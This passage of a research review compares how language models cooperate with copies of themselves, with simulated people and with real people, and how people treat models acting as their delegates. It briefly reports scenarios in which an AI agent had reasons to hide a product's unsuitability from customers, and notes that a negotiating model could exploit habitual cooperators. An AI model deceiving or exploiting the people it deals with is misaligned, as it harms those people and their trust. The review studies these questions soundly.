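If the decline was steady, people who followed GPT-5.2's descriptions lost about 46 points of accuracy between the first round and the last. Zeng and colleagues set GPT-5.2's built-in reasoning to "none" so that it would reply quickly, though their instructions still led it to reason before each message or move. Jones and colleagues set GPT-5's to "low". The different models and settings, the different pictures or the fixed roles could explain why copies failed in one study and succeeded in the other. The studies agree more closely on pairs of a person and a model, since neither study found that such pairs learned to understand each other as well as two people did.

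Training can partly address this. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that ordinary language models developed shorter, stable descriptions only after further training. Jones and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Vaduguru and colleagues, who rewarded a model both for being understood and for being brief. The model then formed conventions with human listeners, but the listeners never had to get the model to adopt a name they had chosen.

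### Cooking and role-play with live language models

When both players act at once, speed matters more than vocabulary. In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) had 60 volunteers, 15 in each kitchen, play a version of Overcooked in which they could talk to their partner. One partner relied on GPT-3.5 for its decisions, another relied on a smaller, faster Llama 2 model, and the third used GPT-3.5 to interpret requests and Llama 2 to choose the next task. The table gives the average scores.

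| Partner | Time to choose a task | Ring | Bottleneck | Quick | Partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 only | 4.2 seconds | 80.9 | 102.4 | 60.8 | 33.0 |
| Llama 2 only | 2.3 seconds | 92.5 | 103.8 | 71.2 | 57.7 |
| Both | 1.1 seconds | 114.4 | 130.3 | 117.2 | 100.3 |

The combined partner's lead over GPT-3.5 alone was smallest in the Bottleneck kitchen, at 27%, and largest in Partition, where it scored three times as much. Partition separates the players completely, so neither can finish a dish alone. In the other kitchens, a person could probably do more of the work when the partner was slow. Liu and colleagues did not have copies play together, so their study can't show whether games between copies would have given the same ranking.

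In *SOTOPIA* (2023), two players act out a scene, such as planning a trip or choosing music, and each has a private goal. People had 40 conversations with GPT-4 and 20 with each other, without knowing who their partner was. On a scale from 0 to 10 for reaching their goals, GPT-4 scored 4.85 with people. People scored 5.95 with GPT-4 and 6.15 with each other, so having a machine partner apparently lowered their scores only slightly.

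The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers chose the 20 scenes they expected it to find hardest. GPT-4 also did the scoring, although human raters found similar trends. GPT-4 had scored highest of four models in games between models, but it was the only one paired with people, so this study can't test whether the ranking holds with people either.

### Choosing a model without testing it on people

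Misleading scores would matter less if games with copies ranked models in the same order as games with people. None of the six studies described here that used live language models had several different models play with both copies and people. The best available evidence compares versions of a single model, and it is more encouraging than the scores.

In three of Liao and colleagues' shorter experiments, the model began with example games and then had three rounds of self-play. In each experiment, the round with the highest score between copies also had the highest or joint-highest score with people, so a developer would have done well to stop there. In one of the mixed-motive experiments, one more round lowered the score between copies only slightly, from 5.8 to 5.6, but lowered the score with people from 5.8 to 3.6.

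*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) allows a similar comparison, with scripted partners instead of copies. It tested four ways of running GPT-4o-mini in a shared-kitchen game. All four chose immediate moves using fast rules that the language model could revise. Two of them were versions of DPT-Agent, in which the model also reflected on the game in the background. The full version also tried to infer what its partner was doing. The human results come from 68 students, 36 in the first kitchen and 32 in the second.

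| Method | Scripted partners, first kitchen | People, first kitchen | People, second kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −6.6 | 99.0 | 115.0 |
| Reflexion | 5.6 | 97.8 | 119.7 |
| DPT-Agent, simpler version | 50.0 | 103.2 | 152.0 |
| DPT-Agent, full version | 52.9 | 111.5 | 160.6 |

The two best methods ranked the same with people. But in the first kitchen, the full version's lead over ReAct shrank from 59.5 points to 12.5, and the smaller lead could be due to chance, given standard errors of 5 to 10 points. Each scripted partner could do only one job, such as preparing lettuce, while people could take over whatever the model neglected. As with the untrained GPT-3.5, a weak model did much better when its partner could help.

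Many researchers still study cooperation without human partners. *MT-PingEval* (2026) measures collaboration by having models exchange private information with each other, so no model has to imitate a human user. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) trains models on role-play between models and uses people only to judge the results. These methods may well identify better models, but someone who only reads a conversation doesn't have to act on a confusing message, as a partner would.

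Even a correct ranking by score may not show which partner people would choose. In the second kitchen, students preferred the simpler version of DPT-Agent, although they scored higher with the full one. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that in Hanabi, a program's scores with copies of itself and with other programs only weakly to moderately predicted how much people liked it. The score people reached with the program was also a weak predictor, and moves that looked irrational to them could put them off.

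## Whether simulated people can stand in for people

Language models can nearly match how often people cooperate with each other in simple games, at least after researchers adjust the instructions. They are worse at reproducing how much people differ from one another. The evidence is weakest that they can predict how people will treat a machine, which is the most important prediction for studying mixed play between people and AI. In two 2026 studies, models simulating people gave a misleading picture of how real people dealt with an AI system.

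### What a simulation has to get right

A simulated participant is a language model instructed to act as a human subject would, unlike a copy in self-play, which acts as itself. Suppose a company wants to know how customers would treat its new negotiating model and asks a second model to play the customers. The company can rely on the result if the simulated customers make the same choices on average as people, vary as much in their choices, and react to the negotiating model as people would.

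Most researchers check simulations against existing data, often from games between people, which can't test the last of these requirements. In the Trust game run by Karpus and colleagues, 75% of Americans shared equally with a person, but only 34% did so with an AI. Simulated participants that ignored who the partner was could match the first figure, but would then overestimate the second by 41 percentage points.

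Researchers could test this directly by telling a model that it is a person facing an AI and checking whether it reproduces the 34%. They would need human results that weren't in the model's training data. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) says that researchers making claims about people must show that the simulation matches them, while those studying AI behaviour itself can also learn from the differences.

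### Average choices in simple games

The best result for simulated participants in cooperation games comes from Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*. They used data from a 2014 games festival in Barcelona, where more than 500 visitors played single-round games against random opponents. Mutual cooperation was always worth 10 points and mutual defection 5. The payoff for cooperating with a defector ranged from 0 to 10, and the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 5 to 15. This gave 121 games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the Stag Hunt.

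Three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then played each game 20 times. The table compares their cooperation rates with those of people and with the Nash equilibrium. The typical error is the square root of the average squared difference from people's rates across the games.

| Source of the choices | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
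| People | 48.0% | | |
| Llama | 40.2% | 0.89 | 18 points |
| Qwen | 56.8% | 0.79 | 25 points |
| Mistral | 72.2% | 0.70 | 30 points |
| Nash equilibrium | 50.0% | 0.78 | 31 points |

Llama predicted people's behavior better than the equilibrium did, but the equilibrium's predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with that behavior, so much of the pattern follows from the payoffs. Some of Llama's error is also due to chance, because 20 tries give only a rough estimate of a cooperation rate.

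Llama did this well only after much help. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked it for a one-letter answer, its choices looked almost random. They then let it reason at length, led it through the steps, and had Qwen discard answers with errors. They also rewrote the instructions several times after reading the models' responses, for example to explain that the game was not a contest. The result shows what one of three models can do after this much adjustment, but a researcher without human data for comparison would not know which model to choose.

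The "predict" in the title refers to Llama's predictions for another 320 games, with payoffs outside the original range. Cera Palatsi and colleagues registered them in advance so that others could test them on people, but did not run that test themselves.

Results with other instructions are much less encouraging. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, from October 2026, Gao and Raffo had five small open models play 100 rounds each, either with the same partner throughout or with partners presented as changing. The human data come from a 2022 experiment with about 90 people in each condition.

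| Player | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

People's cooperation fell by almost half when partners changed, but none of the five models showed a comparable drop. Falcon 7B cooperated more than 87% of the time whether partners stayed the same or changed, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more when they changed. Someone who studied these models in place of people would have concluded that keeping the same partner hardly affects cooperation, or even that changing partners increases it.

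The study is small, however. Each model seems to have played only once in each condition, and Gao and Raffo report no significance tests. A second run could easily have produced a different figure for Phi.

The two studies used the same version of Qwen and got nearly opposite results. In Cera Palatsi and colleagues' study, Qwen played close to the Nash equilibrium, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defecting. In Gao and Raffo's, it cooperated in every round, even when told to expect a new partner each time. One study let Qwen reason before choosing, while the other allowed only a single-letter answer, and the games also differed in length and wording. Whether Qwen "behaves like people" therefore depends heavily on how researchers set up the experiment.

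*Nicer Than Humans*, a 2024 paper by Fontana and colleagues, reported that some language models cooperated more often than people. Later results were mixed. Llama cooperated somewhat less than people across the Barcelona games, and the reasoning models tested by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues contributed far less to a public good than people had, but GPT-5.2 nearly always cooperated on its first move. Researchers therefore can't correct for the difference between models and people by subtracting a fixed amount of cooperation.

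Larger reviews cover many kinds of psychology experiment besides games. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Cui and colleagues that repeated 156 experiments with models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, meaning that the effect was statistically significant and in the right direction. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. The 81% is less impressive than it sounds, because a simulation that produces significant effects almost everywhere will reproduce most of the real ones.

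Memorization may also account for some of the agreement. If a model's training data included an account of an experiment, the model can reproduce the published result without being able to predict the result of a new experiment. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios.

Models seem to simulate people best on simple tasks. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) concludes from earlier work that models reproduce many human behaviours when the decision is clearly specified and there is little doubt about how the information bears on it. A conversation with an unfamiliar AI system is neither simple nor well specified. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports that groups of models replicated cooperative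 behaviour from laboratory experiments, but notes that earlier simulations of this kind often lacked a solid comparison with people in similar real situations.

### How much people differ

A simulation can match people's average cooperation rate even if no simulated participant behaves like a real person. The Barcelona researchers sorted their participants into types. About 17% always cooperated and 12% followed no clear pattern. The rest cooperated only under certain payoffs, none of which occur in a prisoner's dilemma. If people without a clear pattern cooperate half the time, about 23% of people should cooperate in that game. A model that cooperates at random 23% of the time would match this average.

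The difference would matter to a developer testing a new negotiating model. If people kept these habits over many rounds, about one in six would go on cooperating with a partner who cheats them. A model that looked for such people could gain a lot by exploiting them. In a simulation where everyone cooperates at random 23% of the time, it would find no such people, and the developer might conclude that it was harmless.

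Cera Palatsi and colleagues aimed only to match averages and say that simulating individuals is much harder. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which models' answers varied less than people's.

One remedy is to give each simulated participant a personality, but this can exaggerate the differences between groups. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, tried this with Port of Mars, a game in which five settlers divide their time between their own projects and a shared life-support system. Players can also claim "dirty" cards, which earn points but damage the system. The game is obscure enough that the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had probably not memorised how people play it. The researchers gave the model descriptions of four worldviews. An earlier experiment had used a survey to sort human players into the same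 four.

| Worldview | Dirty cards, people | Dirty cards, model | Time for the shared system, people | Time for the shared system, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 14.3% | 15% | 51.4 | 13 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 14% | 13% | 52.5 | 17 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 11.5% | 7% | 51.7 | 34 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 8% | 4% | 47.5 | 32 |

The model ranked the four groups correctly for dirty cards, but the gap between the highest and lowest groups was 11 points, compared with about 6 among people. The simulated communitarians also spent about twice as much time on the shared system as the simulated individualists, while people with different worldviews spent similar amounts. The second comparison is uncertain because, according to a caption in the paper, the human figures were unavailable, even though the table includes them.

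Slumbers and colleagues read their results as partial support for simulation. They ran two of the four checks they considered necessary, and one of these showed only that players described as selfish behaved more selfishly than players described as cooperative. The agreement on dirty cards is still somewhat useful, since a researcher might only need to know which group will damage the shared system most.

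Conversations allow a more detailed test of variety. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) took 10,000 real chats between people and AI assistants, half about coding and half about writing. They extracted each person's goal and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals in new chats. A language model then described how each real and simulated user behaved, such as how they made requests and responded to the assistant. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each one.

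The gap between simulated and real users was measured with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets of users are spread identically over the clusters. Two samples of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The best simulator for coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. For writing, the lowest figure was 0.411, from a model trained on some of the same chats, and Gemini's was 0.466.

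Most of the simulators also resembled each other, so switching to a different model may add little variety, but combining simulators that behaved differently brought the results closer to those of real users. These findings concern people who wanted an assistant's help, and who might behave differently towards a model bargaining against them.

### How simulated people react to a machine

In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) had groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents play the same game, in which players collect apples that grow back as long as some remain on the tree. Each group included a trained program that harvested greedily throughout, and the experimenters also removed apples at random. The human groups were therefore in mixed human-AI play, although the program was not a language model.

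The researchers scored each group on how many apples and trees survived, how equally the players shared the apples, and how long they went between apples. People kept their scores high even when the experimenters removed apples often. GPT-4 agents did much worse as conditions got harder, especially when they couldn't communicate. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people left the last apple on a tree while the agents tended to take it. Talking helped the agents considerably but helped people only a little.

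The agents had no instructions to imitate people, and they read a text description of the game while people saw it on a screen. GPT-4 is also an old model. So the study doesn't rule out better simulations, but it shows that a group of models and a group of people can react very differently to the same disruptive partner.

Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, came closer to testing what mixed human-AI play requires. They ran 2,000 conversations in which GPT-4o played both an AI system and the person dealing with it. They then had 290 real people talk with AI agents set up the same way. In two scenarios, a job candidate negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. In the other three, the AI had a reason to hide something, such as a product's unsuitability for the customer.

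One hiring scenario had a fixed number of points to divide. In the other, the start date was worth up to 2,400 points to the manager but only 800 to the candidate, so letting the manager choose it could raise their joint total by 1,600. Cohen and colleagues varied the simulated candidates' personalities and several features of the AI. The most important feature was transparency, meaning the AI sometimes showed its private reasoning to the other side.

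In the simulated hiring talks, personality had the strongest influence and the AI's features mattered little, but the reverse was true with real people. In the sales scenario, ratings for truthfulness, knowledge gained and financial benefit fell when simulated customers could see the AI's reasoning, but rose when real customers could. A company relying on the simulation would have concluded that hiding the AI's reasoning was better for its customers.

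A language model gave those ratings in both cases. Real customers who saw the reasoning rated the AI as *less* truthful, perhaps because they could now see that it had something to hide. The model's ratings, made from outside the conversation, also missed part of the human reaction.

Some of these differences may be due to the sample. There were only about 12 people for each version of the AI in each scenario, and the statistical method provided no significance tests. Only 25 of the 290 participants scored low on agreeableness, while half the simulated people did, which would make personality look less important among real people. The reversal in the sales scenario is harder to explain this way, but a larger study is needed to confirm it.

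The largest direct comparison is about customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play customers of an airline or an online shop in 165 tasks. The same agent, based on GPT-5.2, served both these people and 31 simulators, which are models playing the customer. Companies often test agents with such simulators. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) had already found significant differences between real and simulated users in similar conversations.

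Zhou and colleagues scored how closely each simulator matched people on six measures, from 0 to 100, and took the average. For behaviour, the score for a feature that occurs at rate *M* in the simulator and *H* in people is

100 × 2 min(M, H)/(M + H)

For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest average of any simulator, and the table compares how closely it matched people with how closely separate groups of people matched each other.

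| Measure | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Style of communication | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| How they give information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| How they ask for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Whether the agent succeeds | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Much of the gap between simulated and real people is in style, but most general-purpose simulators also made the agent look better than it was. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators tended to give all the relevant details at once, while people were vaguer and more openly annoyed when things went wrong.

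Better models were not reliably better at simulating people. In a small test, instructions based on the study's own findings lowered GPT-5-mini's average from 70.9 to 64.6. A simulator that does well in one setting may also do poorly in another. HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate people, was almost as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro in Mehri and colleagues' coding chats but scored only 46.9 in Zhou and colleagues' study.

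A developer might accept inflated scores if the simulator still ranked agents correctly. This study can't show whether it does, because the human participants dealt with only one agent. They were also playing customers and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been more patient than someone seeking a refund for a real flight.

### An auction without human bidders

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* is a harder case because its question is about people but its experiments don't include any. It studies common-value auctions, in which the item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows exactly how much. Suppose an item is worth 100 and three bidders each receive an estimate, equally likely to fall anywhere between 80 and 120. The highest estimate will be 110 on average, so if everyone bids their estimate and the winner pays their bid, the winner will lose an average of 10. Economists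 call this the winner's curse, and sensible bidders avoid it by bidding less than their estimate.

ChatGPT and DeepSeek lowered their bids, but not enough to avoid the winner's curse when the item seemed valuable. Feedback from earlier auctions made the problem less severe. Some of the computer agents they faced used the equilibrium bidding strategy, but the study found that this may no longer be the best response when the models bid aggressively.

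This last result can hold without human participants. Once researchers know how the models bid, they can calculate which bids would earn the most against them, and those bids are the same whether a person or a program makes them. The result is useful to bidders and a warning to auction organisers who assume that everyone plays the equilibrium.

The study can't show what people would do. People might notice that the models overbid, and then they might drop out or bid even higher to avoid losing to a machine. Either reaction would change who wins and how much the seller earns. It would also change the feedback the models learn from, so even the findings about the models might not hold in an auction with people.

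Bidders simulated with language models might stand in for people better than equilibrium agents do. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) compared five models with published human results in seven auction settings. Three large models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o, tended to stray furthest from the theory in the same auction formats as people. GPT-4o's rank correlation with people was 0.60, so its ordering matched theirs on roughly four out of five pairs of formats. A reasoning model followed the theory almost exactly in the private-value auctions, so it made too few mistakes to stand in for people.

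But those human results also come from auctions among people. An experiment in which people bid against models would be fairly cheap to run with sealed bids, because each person could play against the models' recorded bids, as Barak and Costa-Gomes's students played against recorded choices in their guessing game.

### Correcting a simulation with human data

Hullman and colleagues accept simulation for exploring ideas and choosing which experiments to run with people, but object to using it in place of people to confirm a claim about them. Even small errors can badly distort a comparison if they differ between the groups being compared. Suppose people cooperate 10 points less with an AI than with a person, and a simulation is 5 points too low for human partners and 5 points too high for AI partners. The errors average to zero, but the simulation shows no machine penalty.

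They prefer to combine a large simulation with a smaller human sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average of all simulated choices + average of (real choice − simulated choice) in the human sample

Suppose simulated participants cooperate with a new model 70% of the time. One hundred real people then play with the model and cooperate 55% of the time, but the simulation had predicted 72% for them. The simulation was 17 points too high for this group, so the corrected estimate is 70 − 17, or 53%. If the simulation predicts individual choices well, this estimate can be more precise than one based on the 100 people alone.

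The correction works only if the human sample comes from the situation being studied. If the 100 people had played with each other and cooperated 68% of the time, the same formula would give 66%, 13 points above a true figure of 53%. Calibration can therefore reduce the number of people needed for a study of mixed play, but those people still have to play with the model.

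## When a model acts for a person

People trust, share and cooperate less when they know that a language model is making their partner's decisions, even if the partner is a real person who will keep the money. When they can't tell, they behave much as they would if a person were deciding. People who delegate to a model therefore have a reason not to disclose it, which complicates the case for requiring them to.

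Delegates also make it harder to tell mixed play from AI-AI play. Suppose a seller would accept 60 for a bicycle, a buyer would pay up to 100, and both leave the haggling to language models, which agree on 95. If the experiment stopped there, it would be recorded as AI-AI play with a joint gain of 40. But the seller decided what to tell their model, and the buyer is the one who has to pay. A buyer who finds the price insulting may still refuse it, which would make the joint gain zero.

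When a person plays against a model that acts for someone else, the game is mixed play, and whatever the person takes from the model is a loss for the person it represents. When two such models play each other, they make all the moves, but people give the instructions and live with the result. When a model only advises, people make all the moves, though the model may have drafted them. Someone who sees only the offers can't tell which players had advice.

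### ChatGPT as somebody's delegate

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how people treat another person's delegate. The online sample of 2,905 people roughly matched the British population in age, gender and education. Participants played the ultimatum game, a trust game, the prisoner's dilemma, the Stag Hunt, and a coordination game in which both players earn more if they name the same planet. They made every decision twice, once as the player who had ChatGPT's support and once as the other player. The researchers had collected the model's choices beforehand from an early version of ChatGPT. Participants learned no results between decisions. At the end, the researchers paired them and paid both for one randomly chosen interaction.

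In one treatment, chance determined whether ChatGPT decided for the supported player. In another, that player chose whether to delegate to ChatGPT. In both, the other player gave one answer for if the supported player made the decision and another for if ChatGPT did. In a third treatment, the supported player could delegate secretly, so the other player gave a single answer without knowing whether ChatGPT had made the decision. The table combines the first two treatments.

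| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Returns to a partner who trusted (out of 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Names the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offers in the ultimatum game (out of 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |

All six differences are statistically significant. The Stag Hunt result probably reflects distrust, because in this version two cooperators get 8 units each and someone who defects on a cooperator gets 5. Defecting is the better choice only for a player who thinks the partner is less than 50% likely to cooperate. ChatGPT always cooperated in this game, so anyone who defected against it earned 3 units less than they would have by cooperating.

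People returned less in the trust game even though their partner had already trusted them, so distrust can't explain the drop. It was small compared with the drop Karpus and colleagues found among Americans whose partner was an AI, in a game where nobody received the AI's points. The drop may have been smaller here because people knew that a real person, the delegate's owner, would get the money, although the two studies also differed in country, payoffs and the kind of AI.

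A person who delegates to a model can lose more from the model's own choices than from other people's reactions to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid each player 5 units and mutual defection paid each 3. If only one player defected, the defector got 8 and the cooperator got 1. Two people who each cooperate 56% of the time earn about 4.4 each on average. ChatGPT always cooperated in this game too. If its partner cooperates 49% of the time, the person ChatGPT plays for earns about 3.0 and the partner about 6.5. Their combined payoff rises from 8.7 to 9.5, but the person who delegated is 1.4 units worse off. About 0.3 of that loss comes from the partner cooperating 49% of the time instead of 56%, and the rest comes from ChatGPT always cooperating.

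People who didn't know whether ChatGPT was deciding treated their partner much as others treated a known human, even though they expected others to delegate often. On an index of how much people's choices raised payoffs, they scored 0.71, compared with 0.69 towards a known human and 0.65 towards ChatGPT. But people in the open treatments answered for both kinds of partner, which may have encouraged them to draw a distinction they otherwise wouldn't have.

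Participants delegated 41% of their decisions when they could do so secretly and 38% when the other player would know. The rate varied a good deal between games. When delegation was secret, it was 28% for Stag Hunt decisions and 55% for decisions about whether to trust. Delegating spared participants from writing a short justification, which probably raised the overall rates. That can't explain the three-point difference, because delegating let them skip the justification in both cases.

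Secret delegation was hard to detect from the decisions alone. Another 647 people saw pairs of decisions, one of them from ChatGPT, and earned a bonus for identifying which one. They did better than chance only in the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. With written justifications, people could identify ChatGPT in every game except the coordination game, mostly because its justifications were more technical than people's.

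Dvorak and colleagues also let some participants personalise ChatGPT by answering seven questions, such as whether they preferred selfishness or altruism. Other participants treated these delegates no better than unpersonalised ones. People who had used ChatGPT before reacted no less negatively than those who hadn't. The experiment didn't test what happens over repeated dealings, or when people can talk with the delegate. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people who were told their partner was a model and could chat with it cooperated with it at least as much as with each other.

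### Whether to disclose a delegate

The EU's AI Act requires transparency about AI-generated content. Dvorak and colleagues warn that such rules may backfire if they ignore how people react, because in their experiment open use of ChatGPT led people to make choices that lowered payoffs. Disclosure could therefore hurt the person a model represents, even if the model behaves well.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) measured more directly what players lose when others think they are AI. In the experiment, 2,234 Americans divided 12 points in groups of three over ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, and the points lost value every second. The screen labeled each opponent as human or AI, but all the players were human and none knew their own label.

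In mixed groups, players labelled as AI earned £0.725 per round and those labelled as human earned £0.879, a gap of about 18%. Most of the gap arose because players labelled as AI got worse terms in the agreements that included them, and the rest because other agreements left them out. Players facing one opponent of each kind first offered about 3.3 points to the supposed human and about 2.5 to the supposed AI. The gap didn't clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

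Earlier public-goods experiments found no penalty in groups that mixed people and supposed machines, but in those games a contribution to the common pot benefits everyone equally. Here players could give one partner less than another. The label seems mainly to have changed who got the money, since groups that appeared to be all AI earned only about 5% less than groups that appeared to be all human.

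Telling people that an AI acts for a person might narrow the gap. Godazgar and colleagues told half the groups that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent, and the other half that their group might include AI agents. The gap was £0.148 with delegates and £0.160 with independent agents. The data are compatible with delegation reducing the gap by about half, but they give little reason to expect that.

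The case for disclosure is that it can help people decide whom to trust. In Dvorak and colleagues' trust game, ChatGPT often trusted others but returned little when they trusted it. Players who knew this would have been right to keep their money; otherwise, they could find out only by losing some. They also couldn't protect themselves by guessing, since the raters mostly failed to recognise ChatGPT's choices. If hidden delegates regularly let people down, people may come to trust everyone less, including those who decide for themselves, but an experiment without feedback can't detect this.

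The argument against disclosure is strongest where an AI label doesn't help people predict how the other side will behave, as in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment. Even where behaviour differs, the label alone is a poor guide, because ChatGPT was safer than a person to cooperate with in the prisoner's dilemma but riskier to trust with money. Dvorak and colleagues recommend combining transparency with measures that build trust, such as independent testing. A seller could then learn how often a buyer's model keeps its agreements. This seems better than secrecy, though neither experiment tested it. There is only modest support for the worry that disclosure would lead people to delegate in secret, since secrecy raised delegation by just three points.

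### Taking advice or handing over control

Some people may want a model's help without letting it decide. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) offered 243 people three kinds of help in the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used. An advisor suggested a move before the player chose, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate made the move without asking. Each person played one game with each kind of help and could ignore it on any turn. All three assistants ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and most of the researchers work for Google DeepMind.

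When participants were asked which they would use again, 44% chose the advisor, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none of them. But groups did best with the delegate, obtaining about 62% of the largest possible joint gain, compared with 54% for groups without AI in the earlier study. Groups with the advisor or the coach did about as well as groups without AI.

The advantage of delegation is uncertain. It was statistically significant before correcting for the three kinds of help tested (p = 0.033), but not after (p = 0.10). The group without AI also came from a different study, and Anwar and Georgalos's experience shows that such comparisons can be misleading.

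Zhu and colleagues think people spoiled good advice by changing or ignoring it. In games with the advisor, accepted trades that began with the model's proposal created an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for those that players proposed unaided. But players chose when to use the model, so they may have used it on turns when better trades were available. The model also took more than 10 of the 60 seconds allowed for a turn, which left players less time to consider its advice and may have kept them from making better use of it.

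Zhu and colleagues hid each player's use of AI from the others so that players would judge offers on their merits, but this also removed any penalty for using a delegate. If players had known which offers came from a model, they might have rejected more of them.

### Markets in which models trade for people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let the company's Claude models buy and sell real belongings for them in an office market in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how it should negotiate. Each person had $100 to spend. The models then traded without consulting the employees, even to approve a deal.

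Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and employees exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of them. In that version, every model was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest, and the models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other versions, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

Opus, the stronger model, got its users better prices. The same item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was the seller and cost $2.45 less when Opus was the buyer, compared with a median price of $12. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The price differences only moved money from one employee to another. The extra deals might have benefited both sides, but some may have replaced deals that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

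Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but the comparison included too few people to show this. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. Ratings of the deals' fairness were almost identical. Even if 70% of all users preferred their results with Opus, a sample of 28 would show a statistically significant preference only about half the time.

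Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices or to the chance of a sale. This finding is weaker than the one about models, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but let people choose their own instructions. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions did get about $6 more per item, mainly because they had named higher asking prices in the interview. An asking price is also an instruction, so these sellers may have got more by asking for more, though some may have had more valuable things to sell.

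In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a five-minute chat what they liked to read, and models then traded the books for them. The employees also ranked ten books to test how well the models understood their tastes. The models ordered 61% of pairs as the employees did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic found that the models traded well with what they knew, and that the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the employees. When Anthropic reran the trading with other models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

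Independent research suggests that the person a model acts for affects the outcome more than Anthropic found. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for models that bought and sold on their behalf, and the researchers compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. Results varied at least as much when models negotiated as when people did. Who wrote the instructions often mattered more than the information or code the models shared, and some people were much better than others at getting a model to pursue what they wanted. Anthropic's result may differ because its employees know Claude unusually well and because Claude interviewed them about what they wanted. People who have to write instructions unaided may differ more in how well they do it.

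The competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran also depended on people's instructions, which entrants kept revising, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). MIT Sloan, the business school behind the competition, reports that the models followed some classic principles of human negotiation but also used new tactics specific to bargaining between agents. The negotiations used set scenarios, so entrants had none of their own belongings at stake.

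Anthropic notes that its results on model strength resemble those of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which models haggled over real consumer products. The similarity makes the finding about Opus and Haiku more believable, but it can't confirm that owners fail to notice, because the models in the 2025 experiment had no owners.

### Do delegates make AI-AI play the case that counts?

If people let models handle most of their dealings, AI-AI play might become the most important kind to study. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues expected cooperation to move in this direction, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that interactions between agents could soon outnumber those that involve people directly.

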